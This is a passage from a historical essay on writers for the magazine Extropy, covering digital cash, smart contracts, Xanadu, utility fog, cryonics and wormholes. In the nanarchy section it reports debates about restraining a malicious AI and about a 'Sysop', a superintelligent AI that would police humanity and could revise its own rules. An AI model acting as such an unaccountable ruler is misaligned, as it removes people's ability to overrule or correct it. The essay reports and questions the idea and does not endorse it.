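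None of this prevents double spending. The customer can copy 7 and 28 as often as he likes, and every copy will pass the check. So the bank has to keep a list of the coins it has already accepted, and the shop has to consult the bank before handing over the goods. Finney admitted that this was inconvenient. Chaum and two colleagues had designed an offline version that keeps a customer anonymous unless he spends the same coin twice. However, it identifies a cheat only after he has spent the coin again, when he may have no money left to repay.

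Both versions need a bank, and a bank can fail or a government can close it. Finney expected financial regulation to slow the idea down, and reported a prediction that its first success might be an illegal market in information. Chaum's company, DigiCash, went bankrupt in 1998.

### Private money and Bitcoin

Finney's notes could be backed by dollars or gold, so his scheme changed who could see a payment but not necessarily who created the money. Issue 15 covered the creation of money. Reboil lists an introduction to digital cash by Mark Grant, an article on its economics by Lawrence H. White, and More's article on Hayek. In 1976 Hayek had proposed that private firms issue competing currencies under their own names, and he expected people to abandon any that lost value. White was known for his work on free banking, a related system in which private banks issue notes that customers can exchange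 for an asset such as gold, as Scottish banks did in the eighteenth century.

Szabo wanted money that needed no issuer. He devised "bit gold" in 1998 and described it publicly in 2005, but never built it. People would create bit gold by solving puzzles that take a computer a lot of work but whose solutions others can check at once. Each solution would set the next puzzle, and a register spread across many computers would record who owned what. Because faster computers would make later solutions easier to produce, dealers would have to sort the solutions into bundles of equal value.

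Finney did build something similar. His reusable proofs of work, released in 2004, started from an existing idea for deterring junk email, in which the sender has to solve a puzzle for each message. Each solution can be used only once. Finney's server would take a solution, check that nobody had used it before, and issue a signed token of the same value. The owner could give the token to someone else, who would exchange it for a new one. Although the system still depended on a single server, that server ran on a tamper-resistant processor that could prove to users which program it was running, so that not even Finney could make tokens without solving puzzles.

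A person or group using the name Satoshi Nakamoto launched Bitcoin in January 2009, replacing the server with a public ledger. Thousands of computers keep copies, and whoever solves the latest puzzle adds the next batch of payments. The puzzles get harder as computers get faster, so the coins don't need sorting as bit gold would have. Double spending fails because everyone can see that a coin has already moved. The ledger also lets anyone follow a coin from one pseudonym to the next, as the police often do. Bitcoin removed the need for Chaum's bank but gave up much of the privacy that Finney had wanted electronic cash to protect.

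White, who went on to teach at George Mason University, has pointed to bitcoin's fixed supply schedule as an economic weakness, because a change in demand can affect only the price. The private issuers Hayek proposed would have adjusted the supply of their money to keep its value steady.

Finney was one of the first people to take Nakamoto's proposal seriously and to run the software. Prisco's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics* notes that he was also the first to receive a Bitcoin payment. Alcor preserved him at low temperature on 28 August 2014. Some people have concluded that Finney was Nakamoto. Others have concluded that Szabo was, mainly because bit gold is so similar to Bitcoin and because Szabo's writing style has something in common with Nakamoto's. Both men denied it, and neither claim has been proven. Finney's published emails with Nakamoto suggest that they were two different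 people but can't prove it. The best evidence would be a message signed with one of Nakamoto's known keys, and nobody has produced one.

### Contracts that enforce themselves

Szabo's best-known article, *Smart Contracts*, appeared in issue 16. The online version (Szabo 1996) is a partial rewrite, with "Digital Markets" in its subtitle instead of the magazine's "Digital Free Markets". Szabo defined a smart contract as "a set of promises, specified in digital form", together with the protocols the parties use to carry them out. He added that smart contracts did not involve artificial intelligence.

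Szabo's simplest example of automated enforcement was a vending machine. Anyone with coins can make a contract with the owner, and the machine takes the money and dispenses the product and change. The owner doesn't need to know or trust the customer, because breaking into the machine costs more than the coins inside are worth. Szabo wanted to make breaking other contracts just as unprofitable.

*The Idea of Smart Contracts* (Szabo, 1997) develops his second example, a car bought on credit, in stages. A digital lock that opens only for the owner stops thieves, but it also stops the lender from repossessing the car. So the designer adds a back door for the lender, then restricts it to open only if the owner has missed payments for a certain time. The last payment closes it permanently. Szabo saw that the contract would need exceptions, since it would be "rude" to switch off a car doing 75 miles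 an hour. American lenders have since installed starter-disabling devices in the cars of many borrowers with poor credit, and some drivers have complained of losing power in traffic.

Szabo wanted each party to be able to see whether the other had kept the agreement, and to prove it to an arbitrator. He also wanted outsiders to learn and control as little as possible, an aim he called "privity". These aims conflict, because proving something to an arbitrator means revealing information to an outsider. As a compromise, he proposed breaking confidentiality only when there was a dispute.

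In a September 1995 message to the cypherpunks, Szabo explained his political motive. He wrote that commerce depended on the threat of violence, usually by the police, to collect debts and deter fraud. He did not expect such threats to disappear, but thought good protocols could reduce the need for them. Near the end of the article, though, he imagined private legal firms much like those in Bell's "Privately Produced Law". They would hold claims on their customers' bank accounts and investments to cover any harm the customers did, and would forbid risks such as an uninsurable nuclear plant.

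Smart contracts became common after 2015, when the Ethereum network began running them on a blockchain, a shared ledger like Bitcoin's. In a typical one, a borrower deposits $150 worth of one digital currency to borrow $100 of another. If the deposit falls too far in value, the program sells it to repay the debt. Like Szabo's car loan, this arrangement uses collateral and automatic enforcement. But Ethereum contracts lack much of the privity he wanted, because anyone can inspect them and their payments. Most also deal only in assets recorded on the same ledger. A program can't confirm that a shipment of shoes has arrived, for example, unless a trusted source reports it.

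Many of these contracts also leave out the arbitrator, so they face the main objection to smart contracts, which is that code can carry out an instruction but can't settle what the parties meant by it. In 2016 investors put about $150 million into The DAO, a fund run by a program on Ethereum. Its terms gave the code priority over any written description of it. Somebody found a flaw that allowed the same money to be withdrawn repeatedly before the program updated the balance, and used it to take roughly a third of the fund. Under the fund's terms, this was arguably not wrong. Most of Ethereum's users disagreed and changed the ledger to return the money, while a minority kept the old version running as a separate currency.

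The case was awkward because people had to decide what the investors had intended, and the system gave them no proper way to do it. Prisco concluded from it that he did not want inflexible software making important decisions for people. In *No Mods, No Masters*, Sobel and Grimmelmann reach a similar conclusion about online speech, calling the hope of replacing moderators' judgement with unchangeable code a mirage.

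The objection is less damaging to Szabo's own proposal. He began from the lawyers' idea that a contract is a "meeting of the minds", and warned against "smart fine print", meaning software that acts in ways one party can't see. His example was a shop till that links customers' names to their purchases without telling them. He also kept a role for arbitrators, and suggested giving one a key so that a lien would need the arbitrator's signature. Bitcoin users can now do this with an account that needs two signatures out of three. But the fairness of such a contract depends on the arbitrator, and it saves legal costs mostly when nobody disagrees. Szabo later took a law degree and wrote about the history of money and law.

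### Miller and the tools of criticism

Miller's ideas first appeared in *Extropy* in issue 7, where More described a proposal that Miller and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had made in the 1980s to run computers as markets. Each piece of a program would own its data, which no other piece could alter, and would bid for memory, paying more at busy times. Programmers could then build on one another's work without understanding how it worked internally. Miller and Drexler also suggested that bidding might help determine which parts of a neural network deserved credit for a success. Backpropagation, the method they hoped to improve on, is still used to train nearly all neural networks, but cloud computing companies now sell spare capacity at prices that vary with demand.

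David Krieger interviewed Miller in issues 10 and 11. Neural gives the first part the subtitle "Creole physics and the credit theory of identity". In issue 12, *The Open Society and Its Media* (Miller, Tribble and colleagues, 1994) described Miller's main project, Xanadu, a hypertext system that Ted Nelson had conceived in the 1960s. Miller had rejoined the project in 1988, largely because he feared nanotechnology. He thought no individual was clever enough to solve the problems it would raise, so people needed better ways to argue about them.

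Miller drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose ideas and others criticise them. Books and journals support this process poorly, because a reader who finds a claim can't easily find the replies to it. Xanadu's links therefore ran in both directions. A critic could attach a link to a particular sentence without the author's permission, and anyone reading the sentence could follow it to the criticism. If another writer quoted the sentence, the criticism would appear there too.

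Miller's best argument for two-way links was that one-way references can mislead even a conscientious student about a rival school of scholars. The references in her own school's papers lead her to the rival work that her school has criticised most successfully, so the more she checks, the surer she becomes that the other side is wrong. To find the best attacks on her own school, she has to follow links backwards, from a paper to the later papers that cite it, which Google Scholar now lets her do with one click.

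Two-way links would also attract junk. Miller gave the example of the First Amendment, to which many people would attach comments. He proposed letting readers filter links by who had endorsed them, much as people choose film reviewers. But readers might choose endorsers who already agree with them, which would again separate the schools of thought that the links were meant to connect. The social network X has tried to avoid this problem with Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a post only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Miller also hoped that readers would notice when nobody had answered an argument. That works only if enough people have tried to answer it, and arguments on the internet often go unanswered because few people are interested.

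Xanadu's server was running by the time the article appeared, but it had bugs. Miller and his co-authors mentioned the World Wide Web in a footnote. The Web had simpler, one-way links, and within a few years it was far more widely used than Xanadu.

### Nanarchy

By 1994 Miller no longer thought that better media were the only hope of surviving nanotechnology. He thought another possibility was to build machines to police it. The *Nanotechnology Glossary N* (2008) credits him with the word "nanarchy", for law enforcement by tiny machines or robots without human control. It defines a "nanarchist", however, as someone who evades government control to use nanotechnology.

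Finney, Szabo, Hanson, Drexler and Jamie Dinkelacker took part in a forum on the subject in issue 12, which Reboil's *Robin Hanson* dates to 1994. Drexler had already proposed "active shields" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, defensive machines that would protect the world from dangerous self-copying ones much as an immune system protects a body. A libertarian might like a police force that followed fixed rules and did not seek power for itself, but nobody could overrule it if the rules turned out to be wrong. The DAO had the same problem on a far smaller scale.

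In a message to the Extropians list in August 1996, Hanson argued that law and military deterrence would restrain even a malicious AI. He said people would hunt it down and kill it, and could threaten its kin too if that threat wasn't enough. His argument depends on the rest of society staying stronger than the AI, and on the AI caring what happens to itself or its relatives.

In August 2001 the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found, was discussing a "Sysop", a superintelligent AI that would stop people from using dangerous technology against one another. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, thought the magazine's article on nanarchy had already covered many of the same issues. He compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who would need to know what everyone wanted. He argued that as society grew more complex, its ruler would have to grow too, until it spent most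 of its resources watching itself. He preferred a society that kept changing and developed new defences as new dangers appeared.

Brian Atkins of the institute replied that the Sysop need only be as intelligent as the cleverest being it watched, and could copy itself as society expanded. He compared it to a constitution, which prevents certain acts and leaves people free to do the rest. A country can amend its constitution, but Atkins said that the AI might change its mind if a better way turned up, which leaves the decision with the AI. Sandberg's alternative assumes that somebody survives each disaster, and Atkins doubted this once billions of people had such powers.

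Miller later worked on limiting what computer programs can access. Most programs run with all of their user's permissions, so a card game can read the user's email. In E, a programming language that he and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, a program can use only what another program has given it. The card game would get only a window to draw in. In 2000 he and two colleagues showed how to program money and smart contracts this way. He later worked at Google and helped bring the same approach to JavaScript, the main programming language of the web.

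In 2018 Miller co-founded Agoric, named after his market proposals of the 1980s, with Dean Tribble, a co-author of the Xanadu article. Agoric lets programmers write blockchain contracts in a secured form of JavaScript. In *Gaming the Future*, a 2022 book with Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson, he argued for handling powerful technologies, including AI, through voluntary cooperation among many parties that keep one another in check, instead of trusting a single ruler to keep everyone safe.

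## Nanotechnology, cryonics and the lesser-known regulars

While Miller worried about the dangers of nanotechnology, J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, wrote about its household uses. Hall published five pieces in *Extropy*. The best known, "Utility Fog", ran in issues 13 and 14.

### Hall and utility fog

In *Utility fog*, a paper for a NASA conference, Hall (1993) proposed tiny robots that would link arms to form an object. Most people who wrote about nanotechnology imagined robots that would build the object atom by atom instead. Each of Hall's robots, or "foglets", would have a round body 10 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) across, about the size of a human cell, and twelve telescoping arms 50 microns long. Each arm would end in a gripper that locks onto a neighbour's. Enough joined foglets would form what Hall (1994), in *Utility Foglet*, called a "robot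 crystal".

To change the object's shape, the foglets in one layer would hold on to one another and move hand over hand across the next layer at up to 5 metres a second. With about 100 layers to a centimetre, the top of a slab one centimetre thick could move at 500 metres a second relative to the bottom. An extra arm on each foglet would act as an antenna for light and set the colour of the surface. A coffee table could then turn into a chair, or sink into the floor until needed.

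Hall went further and proposed filling the whole room with fog. The foglets would imitate air by flowing out of your way, and furniture would be a pattern passing through them, as a picture of a car moves across a screen. Fog inside a car would lock solid around you in a crash. The fog could not imitate food, tastes or smells, and you would need goggles to see because it would not be transparent.

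Hall's figures for strength are reasonable. The foglets' struts would withstand 100,000 pounds per square inch, but they fill only 3% of the space and only about a third of them pull in any one direction, so the material as a whole would withstand 1,000. That is stronger than concrete under tension and far weaker than steel. But the weight he gave for a foglet, 20 micrograms, can't be right, because he also said it contains five quadrillion atoms, and that many carbon atoms weigh about 0.1 micrograms. His figure for density gives nearly the same weight.

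The fog's total weight is a more serious problem. The fog would be a fifth as dense as water, so the amount needed to fill a room of 50 cubic metres would weigh ten tonnes, well over twice the load that house floors are designed to carry. Anyone inside would also depend on the software to be able to lift an arm.

Nobody has built a foglet. Hall assumed that a cubic micron of computer could carry out a billion instructions a second, but the densest chips now have a few hundred transistors per square micron, and even the first commercial microprocessor, in 1971, needed 2,300. In 2014 a team at Harvard got 1,024 robots to arrange themselves into flat shapes such as a star, but each robot was about three centimetres wide. In 2025 researchers in Pennsylvania and Michigan reported robots less than a third of a millimetre long, with their own sensors and computers. These are not much bigger than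 foglets would be, but they swim in liquid and have no arms.

Hall founded the internet newsgroup sci.nanotech and moderated it for ten years. According to Tertulia's *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he was later president of the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation that Drexler co-founded. His book *Beyond AI* grew out of an earlier essay, "Ethics for Machines", and argues that advanced AIs should have a conscience, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. J. Storrs “Josh” Hall*.

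J. Storrs Hall's most widely read book, *Where Is My Flying Car?*, is about why technology has disappointed people like him. Winter (2022), in *J. Storrs Hall on getting lost in stagnation*, recalled finding it as a self-published e-book. Winter's employer, Stripe Press, reissued it in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, Hall argues that growth slowed after the 1970s because energy use stopped rising, which he blames on countries' failure to switch to nuclear power. The cause could also run the other way, since a slower economy needs less energy. France switched most of its electricity to nuclear power and its growth slowed too, though Hall could answer that the French mainly replaced oil instead of using more energy.

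### Why cryonics is hard to sell

Keith Henson and Arel Lucas always wrote for the magazine together, contributing "Darwin's Difficulty" to issue 2 and "A Memetic Approach to 'Selling' Cryonics" to issue 7. Both had signed up with Alcor and wanted to know why so few other people did when it might save their lives. They answered at length in *A Theoretical Understanding* (1992), an essay that Henson posted to a cryonics newsgroup.

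Henson and Lucas began with a man called Oz, who died without making arrangements to be frozen even though a close friend, Dave Kekich, had long been active in cryonics. Kekich blamed his own salesmanship for Oz's failure to sign up, but Henson and Lucas thought the cause was evolution. They used the biologist Richard Dawkins's concept of memes, which are ideas and habits that people copy from one another and that compete and change somewhat as genes do.

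They argued that early humans became able to foresee their own deaths as they got better at planning ahead. This was dangerous, because a person brooding about death might not notice "something large, furry, and not in the least concerned about angst". Belief in an afterlife stopped the brooding, so believers raised more children, and genes for clever and easily troubled minds could spread along with the beliefs. Religions then competed for followers. Since most people hold only one religion at a time, the ones that lasted taught their followers to ignore the others.

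Henson and Lucas thought of cryonics as medicine, no more exciting than a pacemaker. But it also changes how people think about death, so the two suggested it has to compete for the place in the mind that a religion usually occupies. They also drew on Marvin Minsky's proposal that minds contain "censors" that steer thoughts away from certain subjects. A censor for death would explain why people who agree with cryonics still put off the paperwork for years.

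They admitted that the part about religion and early humans was "rank speculation". It also seems to imply that people without a religion would readily sign up for cryonics, but hardly any atheists have. The censor might explain this, but if it does, competition from religion isn't needed to explain why so few people sign up.

A simpler explanation is that most people doubt cryonics will work. R. Michael Perry, another contributor to *Extropy*, tried to calculate the odds in 1989. According to a correction in *Cryonics* (1989), his calculations assumed seven social conditions, including that revival would be cheap enough. If seven independent conditions each have an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all is 21%, without counting the risk that doctors couldn't repair the brain.

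Henson and Lucas had no method for signing up the whole world for cryonics, but they suggested first telling people about nanotechnology and the idea that the mind is a kind of computer, since people who accept these ideas find cryonics easier to believe. They also thought older people might be afraid of waking up without friends, and proposed sending Alcor's oldest members to talk to them. Alcor was growing by about 30% a year, and they said spectacular growth over the next decade or two would not surprise them. Growth of 30% a year would have increased its membership 190-fold in twenty years. Alcor had a few hundred members in 1992 and still has fewer than two thousand.

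Henson had come to memes through his interest in space colonies. In 1975 he co-founded the L5 Society, which promoted the physicist Gerard O'Neill's plan for colonies in orbit, and ten years later he wrote an article that used memes to explain its members' devotion. Lucas suggested the name "memetics" for the study of memes, as the writer Douglas Hofstadter acknowledged. In the 2000s Henson used evolution to explain cults and wars, arguing that people who expect hard times become more receptive to ideas that lead to war. He also returned to one of the L5 Society's main projects, satellites that would collect sunlight and beam the energy to the ground. The main obstacle is the cost of launching them. In September 2025 he was still taking part in the online discussion group *power satellite economics*.

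### Price's wormholes

Michael Price, a British contributor, wrote about space travel in *Traversable Wormholes* (issue 11). He started from the problem that uploaded people might think a million times faster than we do. A message to the nearest star would then seem to them to take millions of years, and Price argued that no trading civilisation could hold together over such distances.

A wormhole is a hypothetical short cut between two places. The physicist Kip Thorne and his students had worked out what would hold one open, after Carl Sagan asked physicists for a plausible means of travel for his novel *Contact*. Price proposed keeping one mouth of a wormhole at home and sending the other away on a ship at nearly the speed of light. Time passes more slowly on a fast ship, so a ship that kept accelerating at a comfortable rate would pass the Andromeda galaxy after 15 years by its own clock.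 Seen through the wormhole, the clocks at the two mouths always agree, and Price called this shared time "empire-time". Somebody at home could therefore wait 15 years, step through and be at Andromeda. By ordinary reckoning she would arrive more than two million years in the future, but she could step back and be home the same day.

But if the travelling mouth returned, the wormhole would become a time machine. Price relied on the physicist Matt Visser's 1993 argument that quantum effects would destroy the wormhole or push its mouths apart before this could happen. Price therefore ruled out the time loops that Moravec had proposed using as computers two issues earlier.

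The same effects would discourage interstellar war. An alien civilisation would have its own empire-time, and a lone wormhole that entered its territory would collapse. A large fleet might force its way in, but as it approached the aliens' home it would meet defenders from later and later dates, with better weapons. Price expected civilisations to send slow probes, negotiate and eventually join their networks. The argument is ingenious, but it assumes that no invader could build up an overwhelming lead first, and Price himself raised the possibility that one could.

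It also assumes that somebody can build a wormhole. A mouth one metre across would need about 10²⁷ kilograms of negative mass, roughly half the mass of Jupiter with the sign reversed, and physicists know of negative energy only in minute amounts. Visser's mechanism is still unproven. Price had hoped to send probes beyond the edge of the observable universe, but astronomers found in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, so a probe leaving now could never reach galaxies more than about 17 billion light years away.

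Hanson followed with "Wormhole Warfare" in issue 12. Price had also suggested that a crowded civilisation could make extra "basement universes". In issue 13, Carl Feynman, an engineer and son of the physicist Richard Feynman, wrote a spoof advertisement for one, the Galactomatic-1000.

### Levy's course in neural networks

Simon D. Levy wrote more for *Extropy* than anyone except the editors. Reboil lists 14 items, including a seven-part course called "Neurocomputing" that ran from issue 4 to issue 13. Levy had studied linguistics, and in issue 12, by then signing himself "Simon! D. Levy", he asked whether logical languages might be "a path to posthuman rationality".

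The second part of the course dealt with perceptrons, the simplest neural networks. A perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose there are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and both weights are 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the perceptron switches on only when both inputs are 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it switches on when at least one is. A simple rule adjusts the weights after each wrong answer, so nobody has to choose these numbers in advance.

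But no choice of weights will make the perceptron switch on only when exactly one input is 1. Each weight would have to exceed the threshold, so their sum would too, and the perceptron would also switch on when both inputs are 1. Minsky and Seymour Papert drew attention to such limits in 1969. Networks with a middle layer overcome these limits, and backpropagation, which became popular in the 1980s, made such networks practical to train.

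Levy's later parts covered self-organising networks, which find patterns without being given the right answers; artificial life; and genetic algorithms, which breed better solutions from the best of the previous ones. Readers could see in them, in more technical detail, how order might arise without a designer, as More had claimed. The last part was on sequential networks, which take in one item at a time and carry information from each step to the next, so they can handle word order.

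Levy made a career of the subject, taking a doctorate in computer science at Brandeis in 2003. Neurotree's *Simon D. Levy, Ph.D* lists his thesis as "Infinite RAAM: Initial explorations into a fractal basis for cognition". According to Washington and Lee University's *Simon Levy*, he has taught at the Virginia university since 2002 and works on robotics and drone simulation.

With the psychologist Ross Gayler, Levy also worked on a different way for networks to handle structure. A network that only adds up its input words gets the same result for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". In a vector symbolic architecture, each word and each role is a long list of +1s and −1s. You multiply the list for "dog" by the list for "biter", entry by entry, do the same with "man" and "bitten", and add the two results. To find the biter, you multiply the sum by "biter" again. Each list multiplied by itself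 gives all 1s, so "dog" reappears, along with some noise from the other pair. Today's large language models instead learn to track such roles during training, and few researchers work on Levy's approach.

### Four who went on to AI

Peter Voss wrote "Extropy Now!" for issue 17, about overcoming human limits with what was already available. He founded an AI company in 2001 and helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", for AI that can learn to do almost anything a person can. He has since argued that large language models won't reach that level because they don't keep learning after training. The models have become far more capable than his argument suggested, although continual learning is still a weakness.

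Anders Sandberg, who later criticised the proposed "Sysop", reviewed Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* in the same issue. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied AI and other large risks, until it closed in 2024. In 2008 he and Nick Bostrom published a long report on how to emulate a brain. They estimated that modelling the impulses between nerve cells would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that modelling each cell's electrical behaviour in detail would take about 10²². Merkle's highest estimate had been 10¹⁶.

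Peter McCluskey reviewed *Theories of Everything* in issue 11. He became an investor and has written about AI risk on his blog, Bayesian Investor, where he also reviewed Hall's *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018). He took up Hanson's idea futures, and in 2008 he subsidised markets on what would happen under each US presidential candidate.

Phil Goetz wrote two book reviews for issue 15 and later wrote often for LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky started. He disagreed with Yudkowsky's plan to work out what humans really value and build it into an AI. Goetz argued that people's values are mixed up with their instincts and biases, so there may be no separate set of values to extract.

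### The other contributors

Charles Platt, who had questioned More in issue 13, soon wrote about another contributor, Moravec, for *Wired*. *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995) reported Moravec's forecast that robots would reach human intelligence by 2040 and then displace us. Several of the other contributors listed here were already well known when they appeared in *Extropy*.

| Writer | Contribution to *Extropy* | Later work |
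|---|---|---|
| David Krieger | Interviews with Miller, the uploading theorist David Ross and the ageing researcher Roy Walford (issues 10–15) | Untraced |
| Michael Price | Thermodynamics and death (6); wormholes (11) | Wrote a widely read guide to the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics |
| R. Michael Perry | "The Making of a Small World" (9); report on an anti-ageing conference (17) | Worked at Alcor; published *Forever for All*, on cryonics and immortality, in 2000 |
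| Reilly Jones | Essays on consciousness (14, 15); critique of John Perry Barlow's declaration of independence for cyberspace (17) | Untraced |
| Sasha Chislenko | Software that filters what people see and read (16) | Worked at Goertzel's AI company, Webmind; died in 2000 |
| Charles Platt | "Two Questions for Extropians" (13) | Held senior posts in two cryonics organisations; wrote the textbook *Make: Electronics* |
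| Gregory Benford | "Leaping the Abyss" (5); forecasts (15) | Physicist and science-fiction novelist; co-founded Genescient, a company working on ageing |
| FM-2030 | Forecasts and a profile (15) | Futurist; died in 2000 and is in Alcor's care |
| Julian Simon | Two articles against fears about population and resources (11, 16) | Economist; published *The Ultimate Resource 2* in 1996 and died in 1998 |
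| Carl Feynman | Spoof advertisement (13) | Computer engineer |

### Wrong and missing credits

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom were both active on the email list, but neither appears in Reboil's index or in the contents More announced for issue 17, the last issue, which came out when Yudkowsky was sixteen. Deku-shrub almost certainly confused the magazine with the list when introducing the rescued back issues as containing articles on AI "featuring Eliezer".

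Reboil's index leaves out issue 1 and credits 11 of the 18 items in issue 16 to "various". The missing issue doesn't matter here, because Yudkowsky was eight when it appeared and Bostrom was a schoolboy in Sweden. Issue 16 is less certain, because some of its uncredited items are about AI. Goetz scanned that issue and six others, and Prisco (2023), in *Irrational mechanics, draft Ch. 4*, announced searchable scans of the whole run, so readers can check the bylines.

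The index also contains at least two errors. It credits Hall with a sixth piece, but Neural shows that this piece's title is the subtitle of Krieger's first interview with Miller. It also omits Sandberg's review, which More (1996) listed in the contents in *EXTROPY #17 details*. Anyone relying on the index would conclude that Sandberg, like Yudkowsky, had written only for the email list.
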